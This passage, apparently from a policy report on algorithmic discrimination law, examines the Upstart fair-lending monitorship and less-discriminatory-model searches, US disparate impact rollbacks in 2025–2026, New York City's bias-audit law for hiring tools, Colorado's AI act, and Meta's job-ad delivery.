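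Sargeant and Magnusson would accept much of this. They propose no numerical limit, reject the four-fifths rule as a rigid definition of discrimination, and say that a less discriminatory algorithm is no substitute for asking whether to use an algorithm at all. Their formula is meant to organise the questions that a court would ask anyway. Hacker and colleagues also see the law's vagueness as a reason for flexible tools, and theta can differ between groups and uses. They would let organisations choose theta within the limits of discrimination law, or have legislators, regulators or courts set it in areas such as education and housing. Someone then has to defend the chosen value, and justifying 0.5 over 0.7 would require the judgement that Weerts and colleagues say no metric can supply.

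Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) take a middle position in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, based on experiments. They trained models with a fairness constraint on three standard datasets and evaluated them with statistical parity and conditional demographic disparity, which accounts for factors that may justify a difference. The usual example is a university that compares male and female admission rates within each course, since some courses are much harder to enter than others. The constraint worked differently on each dataset, and they concluded that whether a system is legally fair depends on the case and the justification. This supports using measures as evidence while a person decides which factors count as a justification.

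The objection by Weerts and colleagues is strong against anyone who offers a score as proof of compliance, but weaker against a lender that uses one to look for problems. Svea Ekonomi needed no legal theory to compare its predictions with actual repayments for men and women, or for Finnish and Swedish speakers, and could have done so long before a customer complained. But a good result would not have made its use of sex or language lawful.

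Katja Langenbucher, writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2023), doubts that discrimination law is the right instrument for credit scoring. Hard cases that used to be rare, such as whether treating someone worse for a trait closely linked to sex amounts to sex discrimination, will become normal when models use many correlated variables. Langenbucher would concentrate on how regulators design consumer loan markets. FIN-FSA's 2020 release partly follows that approach, because it applies to every bank that grants consumer credit in Finland and does not depend on a refused customer coming forward. In it, FIN-FSA tells banks to ensure that neither their criteria nor the conclusions they draw from them discriminate against a customer or a group, but leaves them to work out how to test for this.

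## The Upstart monitorship and the search for less discriminatory lending models

Lenders in the US face a more specific legal question than the one Finland's supervisor posed, which is whether another way of making the same decisions would work as well and disadvantage a protected group less. In 2020 the online lender Upstart agreed to let an independent law firm investigate that question for its model and publish the results.

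### Three steps and a search

Disparate impact, the nearest US counterpart to indirect discrimination, dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about employment practices. Courts later settled on a three-step test. The claimant first shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The firm must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. If the firm does so, the claimant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the need with less disparity. The third step resembles the EU's necessity test, but the US claimant usually has to produce the alternative.

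A refused borrower can hardly show that a less discriminatory statistical model exists, because that would mean training a rival model on the lender's data. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that firms should do the search. Their developers already try many versions of a model, so they can record each version's disparity along with its accuracy. Under this proposal, a lender that had not made a reasonable search could not claim at the second step of a disparate impact case that its model was necessary.

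This proposal has some precedent. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* that an employer must show that no acceptable alternative exists. But in 1975 the Supreme Court said it was for the claimant to show an alternative, and in 1991 Congress wrote that rule into employment law. Strictly, then, a lender has no general duty to search for alternatives, though it has a good reason to do so before a claimant does.

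The law is also vague about how good the alternative must be. Some courts have required it to be "equally effective", while the federal housing department rejected that wording in 2013. Under the official commentary on the credit rules, the test was whether the business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by other means. Upstart and its monitor disagreed about what that requires.

### How Upstart came to have a monitor

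Upstart's platform, launched in 2014, uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans for banks and investors. Its model predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early, since both affect the return on a loan. The model also uses information about borrowers' education, which Upstart hoped would help people with short credit histories.

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy organisation, reported that applicants who had attended colleges with mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more for Upstart loans than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. On 1 December 2020 the company, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor, working with two teams of data specialists. No court or regulator had ordered the arrangement, so the monitor could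 recommend changes but not impose them. It published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024 and took no position on the Center's disputed finding.

Before the tests began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average entrance test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes so that minority-serving colleges and other colleges had the same average. With this adjustment, a minority-serving college whose graduates earn 10% more than the average for such colleges counts as 10% above the overall average.

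The monitor first looked for proxies and found no single variable likely to stand in for race, national origin or sex. Some variables could predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, which is common in credit data because it records how long people have held accounts. The monitor did not find that their ability to predict age explained their usefulness, but Upstart still tightened its limits on these variables. The test examined one variable at a time, so it could not rule out that the model combined several harmless variables into a proxy.

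The monitor then compared approval rates, using estimates of applicants' race. It did not adjust for income or credit history, because even a legitimate criterion may have a less discriminatory alternative. If a group's impact ratio fell below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule, the monitor would look for other models. In early 2021, women and Black applicants both had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only Black applicants' ratio was below 0.90. The gap persisted into 2022.

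A gap of this kind does not prove a violation, and the monitor had often seen similar gaps in other lenders' models. Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", as quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Those inequities may well explain the gap, but the third step depends on whether another model would perform as well with a smaller gap.

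### How the search works

The monitor's third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), describes a search that any lender could copy:

1. Train many candidate models, using different combinations of the existing variables and different settings for the training process.
2. Measure each candidate's performance and impact ratios on data that it was not trained on.
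3. Discard the candidates that perform worse than the current model by more than a tolerated amount.
4. Choose the one that reduces the disparity most, after checking that it does not create or worsen a disparity for another group.

In this example with invented figures, a lender uses Model A and has trained three alternatives. Accuracy is the share of past loans whose outcome a model predicts correctly. Each model also assesses the same 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants.

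| Invented model | Accuracy | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (in use) | 85.0% | 500 | 400 | 0.80 |
| B | 84.6% | 500 | 430 | 0.86 |
| C | 83.4% | 500 | 460 | 0.92 |
| D | 80.0% | 440 | 430 | 0.98 |

If the lender tolerates no loss, it keeps A. If it tolerates a loss of half a percentage point, only B qualifies, and 30 more Black applicants get a loan. If it tolerates two points, it can choose C and approve 60 more. A lender that tolerates six points and looks only at the ratio would pick D, although C approves more people in both groups.

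### Why near-equal models exist

A less discriminatory model can be as accurate as the one it replaces because a model's mistakes can fall on different people without changing how many there are. Suppose five men and five women apply for a loan, and three in each group would repay. If a model is right about eight of the ten, there are 45 possible pairs of people it could be wrong about. If it wrongly refuses two women, it approves three men and one woman. If it wrongly refuses one woman and wrongly approves another, it approves three men and three women. Developers who look only at accuracy would not see the difference between these outcomes.

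No real model can produce all 45 patterns, because applicants with identical data get identical answers. But developers make many small choices, such as which variables to include and how to fill in missing values, and each leads to a slightly different pattern. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. Black and colleagues conclude that a less discriminatory model almost always exists, unless the current one already makes as few mistakes as the data allow. A model that makes more mistakes leaves more room to redistribute them.

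The monitor's experience was less encouraging. Developers have optimised the current model for one measure, so alternatives often do somewhat worse on it. The main question is then how much worse is acceptable.

### What the monitor found

The monitor based its tolerance on Upstart's own testing method. Upstart divides its past loans into parts, trains the model on all but one, and measures the error on the part left out. It repeats this until it has used every part as a test, then averages the errors. The monitor calculated that, with five parts, the average had about a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of the reported figure on similar data, and a 95% chance of falling within 20. (The points are units of Upstart's own error measure, whose details are confidential.) Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it put the model into use, so the monitor treated any alternative within 10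 points as good enough.

Most candidates made too many errors or did not improve the ratios. The monitor discussed two in detail:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Impact ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
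| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Model 2 qualified, but Model 4 did not. Model 2 predicted defaults as accurately as Upstart's model, so the additional loans would be less likely to harm borrowers who could not repay them. Model 2 looks worse on profit, but the profit figures are calculated as if Upstart's model predicts every borrower correctly, and the monitor found that Upstart's model overestimated defaults.

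The monitor also checked whether a small performance loss in testing persists on later loans. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the monitor had used data up to 2021 to decide which variables to drop, so information from the test period had leaked into the alternative. Like Amsterdam's welfare data, the loan data also contained outcomes only for people who had been selected, in this case for a loan.

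Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished. The monitor therefore recommended that the company apply the monitor's method to future versions, rather than adopt Model 2.

### The dispute over the tolerance

Upstart adopted nearly all of the recommendations, according to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). It now tests for disparities before every model update and searches for alternatives when a ratio falls below 0.90. But it rejected the tolerance, arguing that a tolerance would compromise accuracy, to which the banks and investors it depends on are very sensitive.

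Upstart also had a statistical objection. It compares two models on the same parts of the data and tests whether the difference between them is real. Suppose its model's errors on five parts are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and an alternative's error is five points higher on each. The monitor would calculate an uncertainty of about seven points around the current model's average of 500 and accept the alternative, whose average is 505. Upstart would reject the alternative because its error was higher on all five parts. Both calculations are correct, because the alternative is worse, but by less than the current model's average could easily vary from one sample to another.

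The monitor has the stronger argument that a real difference may be too small to matter. But its interval measures how precisely Upstart knows its model's error, not how much additional error the business can tolerate. With 15 tests instead of five, the monitor calculated an interval closer to five points, which it thought was probably too narrow. Model 2 would only just have met that standard, even though Upstart could have tolerated the same amount of additional error in both cases.

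The monitor mentions another approach that avoids this problem. Some lenders rebuild a model only if its performance drops by more than a set amount, such as 5%, and apply the same limit to the performance loss from a less discriminatory alternative. A lender that tolerates a 4% loss in ordinary use would struggle to explain why it cannot accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

If an alternative model may not lose any accuracy, few will probably qualify, since the current model was chosen for its accuracy. The monitor warned that even elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing". Upstart says its stricter approach can still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. The approach uses a second model to detect disparities in the first and feed them back to it. Because of the cost, Upstart planned to use this technique only if a ratio fell below 0.80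 or the model overestimated a group's default risk. Otherwise, if a ratio was between 0.80 and 0.90, it would use a more traditional search.

The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement. The public can read how the monitor tested the model and why the two sides disagreed, but the third report omits many of the results as commercially sensitive.

### What the search can promise

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) examine objections a lender might raise to searching for a less discriminatory model, including that less disparity must mean less accuracy. They score a model by the share of good payers it approves minus the share of bad payers it approves, with the second share weighted by how costly bad loans are.

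Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants in one group would repay and 800 of 1,000 in another, and a model's score is the share of good payers it approves minus the share of bad payers it approves. A lender who could see the future would approve exactly these 1,700 people and score 1, with a gap of ten percentage points between the groups' approval rates. Refusing 100 good payers in the first group would close the gap with the smallest loss, lowering the score to 1,600/1,700, or 0.94. Laufer and colleagues prove that any model scoring 0.94 or less has an alternative that scores at least as well and has no gap, if the lender may make some decisions at random. A more realistic lender, approving 85% of good payers and 40% of bad ones, scores only 0.45, so the trade-off is unavoidable only for models far more accurate than this one. The proof shows that a better rule exists, but it doesn't show that anyone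 could learn it from the applicants' data.

Finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. But Laufer and colleagues show that a lender with full information about the population can efficiently get as close to that model as it likes. The time a search takes would therefore excuse a lender for missing the very best model, but not for failing to look. Black and colleagues add that some steps take almost no extra work, such as tracking disparity while adjusting a model's settings. In research on US tax audits, predicting how much money an audit would recover, instead of whether there was fraud, reduced disparity without any new data.

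Poor results on new data are a more serious problem. Linear models score people by adding up weighted facts. Gillis and colleagues, as summarised by Laufer and colleagues, use an optimisation program to search for less discriminatory linear models while limiting both kinds of error. The program works on a fixed dataset, so the best model for past applicants may not be the best for future ones. Emily Black and others use the term "D-hacking" for the risk that firms report improvements that exist only in the data they searched.

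Claimants could exploit the same weakness. Laufer and colleagues imagine a rule that approves everyone who repaid in the lender's development data and everyone who applied later. The rule is perfectly accurate on the first dataset and shows no disparity on the second, but it is useless. With enough flexibility, a claimant can nearly always build a model that seems to beat the lender's, and a court has no fresh data to test it on. Laufer and colleagues want courts to ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform as well in future, and to be wary of one that is much more complex than the original.

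They also tested a simple search, retraining a model up to 100 times on random samples of a standard research dataset and choosing the version with the lowest disparity on a separate evaluation set. On a third set, the chosen model's disparity fell on average as they trained more versions, with no loss of performance. But the chosen version was less and less likely to be the best of the batch, because chance has more influence on which version looks best when there are more of them. A lender should therefore report the disparity on data not used to choose the model.

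A lender may choose one of two models that look equally good, and only later learn from new applicants that the other would have treated groups more alike. Laufer and colleagues would judge whether the lender did wrong by what it could have known when it chose, but accept that later data is the best guide to which model it should use from then on. They leave it to courts to weigh these aims.

None of this research establishes how much accuracy loss is acceptable in a less discriminatory model. Laufer and colleagues require an alternative to be at least as accurate as the original in its expected future performance. Black and colleagues use equal accuracy to show that alternatives exist even under the strictest standard, but believe the law may accept somewhat less accurate ones. They would also require firms to justify how they define performance. The monitor, Upstart and the two organisations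 jointly asked regulators for guidance.

### The law since 2025

The federal government instead moved to end disparate impact liability. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. Agencies can rewrite their own rules, although an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

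On 22 April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule, effective 21 July, on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the rule removes all references to disparate impact, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to disadvantaged groups. Upstart had proposed such a programme during the dispute, with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, but the monitor and the two organisations had declined to endorse it.

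The CFPB's main argument is that the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits does not cover the effects of an action, according to KPMG's *CFPB final rules Regulation B Section 1071 and disparate impact liability* (2026). It also points out that the Supreme Court has not recognised disparate impact claims under every anti-discrimination law, as Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB finalizes rule to eliminate disparate impact from Regulation B* reports. The Court did recognise them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so mortgage applicants have a separate basis for a claim, but applicants for ordinary personal loans do not.

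Courts may read the credit law differently. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League (a civil rights organisation) and a Massachusetts association of community developers asked a federal court to stop the changes. Theirs was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Some states still enforce the principle under their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the Massachusetts attorney general's allegations that it had failed to reduce the risk of its AI models harming non-white and non-citizen applicants, according to the office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Orrick's *Massachusetts attorney general settles with student lender for $2.5M* (2025) explains that the case relied on the state's consumer protection law and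 also concerned a rule that automatically refused people because of their immigration status. Earnest must set up a detailed system for governing its models and report regularly on its compliance. No court ruled on the allegations, but the attorney general, unlike Upstart's monitor, had legal powers to act on them.

### The case against disparate impact liability, and for it

Opponents say that disparate impact liability pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law bars. The Mortgage Bankers Association made this argument when it sued to block New Jersey's own disparate impact rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender afraid of a bad ratio might adjust its decisions until the ratio looks acceptable. Opponents can also point to the Upstart dispute, in which specialists spent more than three years without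 agreeing on what the law required of one model.

Defenders reply that without disparate impact liability, a lender can keep an avoidable disparity as long as nobody intended it, and that intent is hard to find in a model. Rouzer (2026) notes in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that lenders still refuse mortgages to applicants of colour more often, whatever their credit score, income or loan size. The source is a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs in the October case. The higher refusal rate is evidence that the problem persists, but it does not show how much disparate impact law has reduced it.

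Black and colleagues respond to the objection that this search is race-conscious. The university admissions programs that the Supreme Court struck down in 2023 considered the race of individual applicants. A developer who compares whole models makes no decision about an individual that depends on race, and the chosen model need not use race at all. Model B in the invented example gives two applicants with the same data the same answer, unlike Hacker and colleagues' method, which adjusts scores by group.

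The answer is strongest where the alternative is equally accurate, because the lender then has no business reason to prefer the original. It weakens as the tolerance for lost accuracy grows. An applicant whom Model A would have approved but Model C refuses could say that the lender accepted more mistakes for the sake of racial balance, and that their refusal was one of them. Black and colleagues concede that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. Upstart's preferred technique, which feeds disparities back into training, is closer to that approach than the monitor's method of choosing among finished models.

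## New York City's law requiring published bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using software to choose among job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Upstart, by contrast, let a monitor examine its lending model by agreement and kept many of the results confidential. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. No other jurisdiction had required bias audits of commercial software before.

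The law puts no limit on how unequal the results may be. An employer whose tool selects women half as often as men can comply by publishing that fact, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### Tools, auditors and notices

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to give people a score, ranking, category or recommendation, if employers use this output to "substantially assist or replace" their own judgement about hiring or promotion. Sorting CVs at the first stage counts as part of hiring. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the quoted phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's opinion.

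The law covers only tools in which a computer determined at least some of the factors and their weights, so it doesn't cover a recruiter's fixed rule, such as rejecting everyone without a degree. It also protects only people who have applied for a specific position. Software that searches a CV database for people to invite is therefore exempt, according to the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

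An auditor counts as independent if they had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool, do not work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, and have no financial interest in either. The department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product, but the employer remains responsible for making sure the audit is done.

The employer must post a summary of the results in the jobs section of its website, or link to it there. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, each group's number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio, and the number of people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown. The employer must also state when it began using the tool.

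Employers must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they will use a tool, and must tell them which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. The notice can be a general statement on the employer's website. It must explain how to request another selection process, "if available", but the employer need not offer one.

Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. The department's own schedule, reproduced by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2022), starts at $375 and reaches $1,500 at the third violation. Candidates cannot sue over a missing audit, but they can still sue for discrimination under other laws.

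### How to calculate the ratio

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, then by race and ethnicity, then by every combination of the two, each time against the most-selected group. In this invented example, 1,000 people apply and the tool selects 450:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 242 | 48.4% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 208 | 41.6% | 0.86 |
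| White | 600 | 288 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Black | 400 | 162 | 40.5% | 0.84 |
| White men | 300 | 150 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 138 | 46.0% | 0.92 |
| Black men | 200 | 92 | 46.0% | 0.92 |
| Black women | 200 | 70 | 35.0% | 0.70 |

The ratios for sex and race both exceed 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, but the combined rows show that the tool selects Black women far less often than white men. Separate results like Amsterdam's would hide this gap.

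Many tools score applicants without selecting any. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. The scoring rate can miss the disparity that matters to applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's scoring rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.33.

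### What the ratio leaves out

The calculation doesn't assess whether the tool can identify good employees. A tool with a ratio of 0.7 might be lawful if it measured something the job required, but the audit doesn't have to cover that.

The audit also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy. The auditor may omit the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, because a single selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. In one of the department's own examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The summary must still give each omitted group's size and selection rate, so a careful reader could work out the missing ratio, but most applicants won't.

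Pooling data from several employers makes small groups larger, but it can hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women at one firm, a ratio of 0.5, and 500 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women at other firms. The pooled figures are 550 of 1,100 men and 505 of 1,100 women, so the first firm can publish a ratio of 0.92 as long as it contributes its own data. The department does not require the firms to be hiring for similar jobs. A firm that has never used the tool may rely entirely on other firms' data.

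If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, and the department sets no standards for it. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Test data appeared in 16% of the reports. One auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the scores gave no information about how the tool treats anyone.

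Missing information was a more common problem. Applicants need not state their sex or ethnicity, and the department forbids auditors to estimate them, as Upstart's monitor did. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' details were missing, and several audits had more people without details than with them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants are unknown, a group's true selection rate must lie between two extremes, in which all of them belong to the group and the tool either rejected or selected every one:

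selected/(applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x)/(applicants + x)

If 150 applicants of unknown sex were added to the 500 women in the table, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 32% (208/650) to 55% (358/650). With the men's rate unchanged, the ratio could be as low as 0.66 or as high as 1.14. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the extremes are unlikely. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, that share would fall to 28%. That is still a lot of uncertainty for ratios that auditors report to two or three decimal places.

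### What employers published

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested the law from a job seeker's point of view. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers then checked what the students had found and invited the employers to correct mistakes.

Students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Students often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses, and students could not see notices that employers email to people who have applied. But those applicants most need an audit they can find before applying.

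Nearly all the published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, however, 53% of audits contain at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a full audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%. None of the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparing men with women alone.

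Dividing each group's rate by the highest rate can never give a ratio above 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the point of comparison. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the earlier figures were no longer available there. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

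### Why silence is uninformative

Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and nobody outside can check, so Wright and colleagues do not conclude that about 95% of the employers with jobs in the city broke the law. If two firms buy the same software, one that gives the score more weight than anything else needs an audit, while one that gives the interviewer's opinion slightly more weight does not. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that employers can properly regard themselves as exempt as long as human managers play the predominant role.

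An employer with no audit on its website may therefore have no such tool, have one that falls outside the definition, be unaware of the law, or have an audit that it prefers not to show. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The share of employers that published a required audit could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. It is 5% if all 253 employers with New York jobs and no posted audit used a covered tool, and 100% if none of them did.

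The researchers and Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may well be right. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

The missing audits may also be worse than the published ones. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a ratio below 0.8 is useful evidence for someone suing under federal or state law. Even at the maximum rate of $1,500 a day, a year of violations costs $547,500 by Wright and colleagues' calculation, and a discrimination case can cost far more. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in the audit industry. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and interviewees thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. These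 accounts are recollections rather than measurements, but they fit the financial incentive to withhold poor results, so the published ratios cannot be assumed to be typical.

### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcers

The department relied on complaints, but people rarely complain when they do not know that software assessed them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective".

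According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

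The difference between one and 17 matters more than the low number of complaints. The reviewers were reading public documents, so the employers' discretion cannot explain it. The word "potential" is necessary because the Comptroller does not decide whether a company broke the law.

The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt expect stronger enforcement as a result, though they write for a consulting firm that sells these audits. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action as of June 2025. In August 2026 the department's web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still listed the 2021 law, the rule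 and the FAQ, with no amendment.

### A first practice and a template

Defenders can reply that the law was a first attempt. Before 2023 hardly any employer published selection rates by race and sex for its hiring software. By late 2024 Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing firms and 31 organisations that had posted audits. They criticised the pooled data and missing details, but without the law they would have had nothing to analyse.

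Wright and colleagues criticize the law, but they think it is most likely to work by making employers pause, measure their tools' results and ask whether they need the tools. The company that stopped using its tools in New York is a small piece of evidence for this. Applicants there may not fare better, though, because the recruiters who took over may be more biased than the software, and nobody has to publish the recruiters' selection rates.

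Other cities and states can learn mainly from the law's mistakes. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes building software to run the required tests and gives lessons for other jurisdictions, including about problems with the data and the impact ratio itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

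A bill in the New York State Senate is the closest imitation of the city's law. It would require employers with at least 100 staff to obtain an impact assessment from an impartial auditor, and would extend protection to every group that state anti-discrimination law covers. Fisher Phillips describes state proposals that would also close the loophole for human decision-makers and let applicants sue developers and vendors.

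### Colorado and other states

Colorado's 2024 act was broader, placing duties on developers to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination in areas well beyond hiring, but it never took effect. Colorado repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). A month earlier, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued over the original act. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended.

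The new Automated Decision-Making Technology Act applies from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls it narrower than the old act but still significant for the systems it covers. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift in focus from the technology to its effects on people.

Colorado's attorney general is writing rules, and the draft of 6 October 2026 contains a presumption about when a system has materially influenced a decision. New York lets employers answer that question for themselves, and a presumption could make it harder for employers in Colorado to argue that they are not covered. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asks for a narrower presumption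 and at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. It also objects that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" is not binding. Consumer and privacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

California's rules on automated decisions, made under its privacy law, also start on 1 January 2027. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act on the use of AI in employment has applied since 1 January 2026, according to AI Law Tracker.

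### What a reader needs besides the ratio

Suppose an applicant finds an audit that gives women a ratio of 0.86. To use that number, the applicant would have to know how many people it covers, how many of unknown sex it omits, and whether the data come from this employer or a pool of others. They would also need the ratio at the employer's real cut-off, not at the median, and a comparable figure for the alternative to the software. If the alternative is a recruiter who selects women at 0.75 of the rate for men, avoiding the software would be a mistake. Wright and colleagues therefore suggest that employers also report on their human selection process.

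Regulators and researchers need a way to identify employers that should have published an audit and didn't. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, in a standard format and in one public archive that keeps old versions. Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any system that scores or ranks job seekers, however much weight the employer claims to give the score. With both changes, a missing audit would be evidence of a violation. The changes would burden firms whose recruiters barely look at the score, but those firms could avoid the requirement by switching the score off.

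It is harder to decide what should follow from a bad ratio. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum, though they admit that any number would be arbitrary and blunt. A minimum of 0.8 would catch the worst tools, but it would also encourage auditors to choose data that produce 0.81, and it would not test whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job. Protecting employers from lawsuits based on their own audits would bring more bad results into the open, but it would weaken the position of the people those results concern.

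A smaller change, requiring that audits with a low ratio be sent to the city's Commission on Human Rights, would not need a new threshold. The department checks whether an audit exists and refers discrimination complaints to the Commission, which can act on them. Because the law does not require this now, the Commission may learn of a low ratio only if an applicant finds the report, understands it and complains.

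## Facebook's job adverts and the rulings of two equality bodies

New York's audits cover software that assesses people who have already applied for a job. People have to see a vacancy before they can apply, and Facebook's software determines which of its users see each job advert. In 2025 the equality bodies of the Netherlands and France both found that Meta, Facebook's owner, discriminated by sex when it showed job adverts to users, although the advertisers had not asked to target men or women.

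### From the advertiser's audience to the auction

An employer who advertises on Facebook supplies a text and a picture, sets a budget and describes an audience, for example every adult within 50 kilometres of Lyon. These are only the people who may see the advert. Each time one of them has space for an advert on their screen, Facebook holds an auction among all the adverts whose audience includes that person, and it usually places the employer's bid itself. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that picks the winner:

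total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking on the advert. The quality score rates the advert's text and picture.

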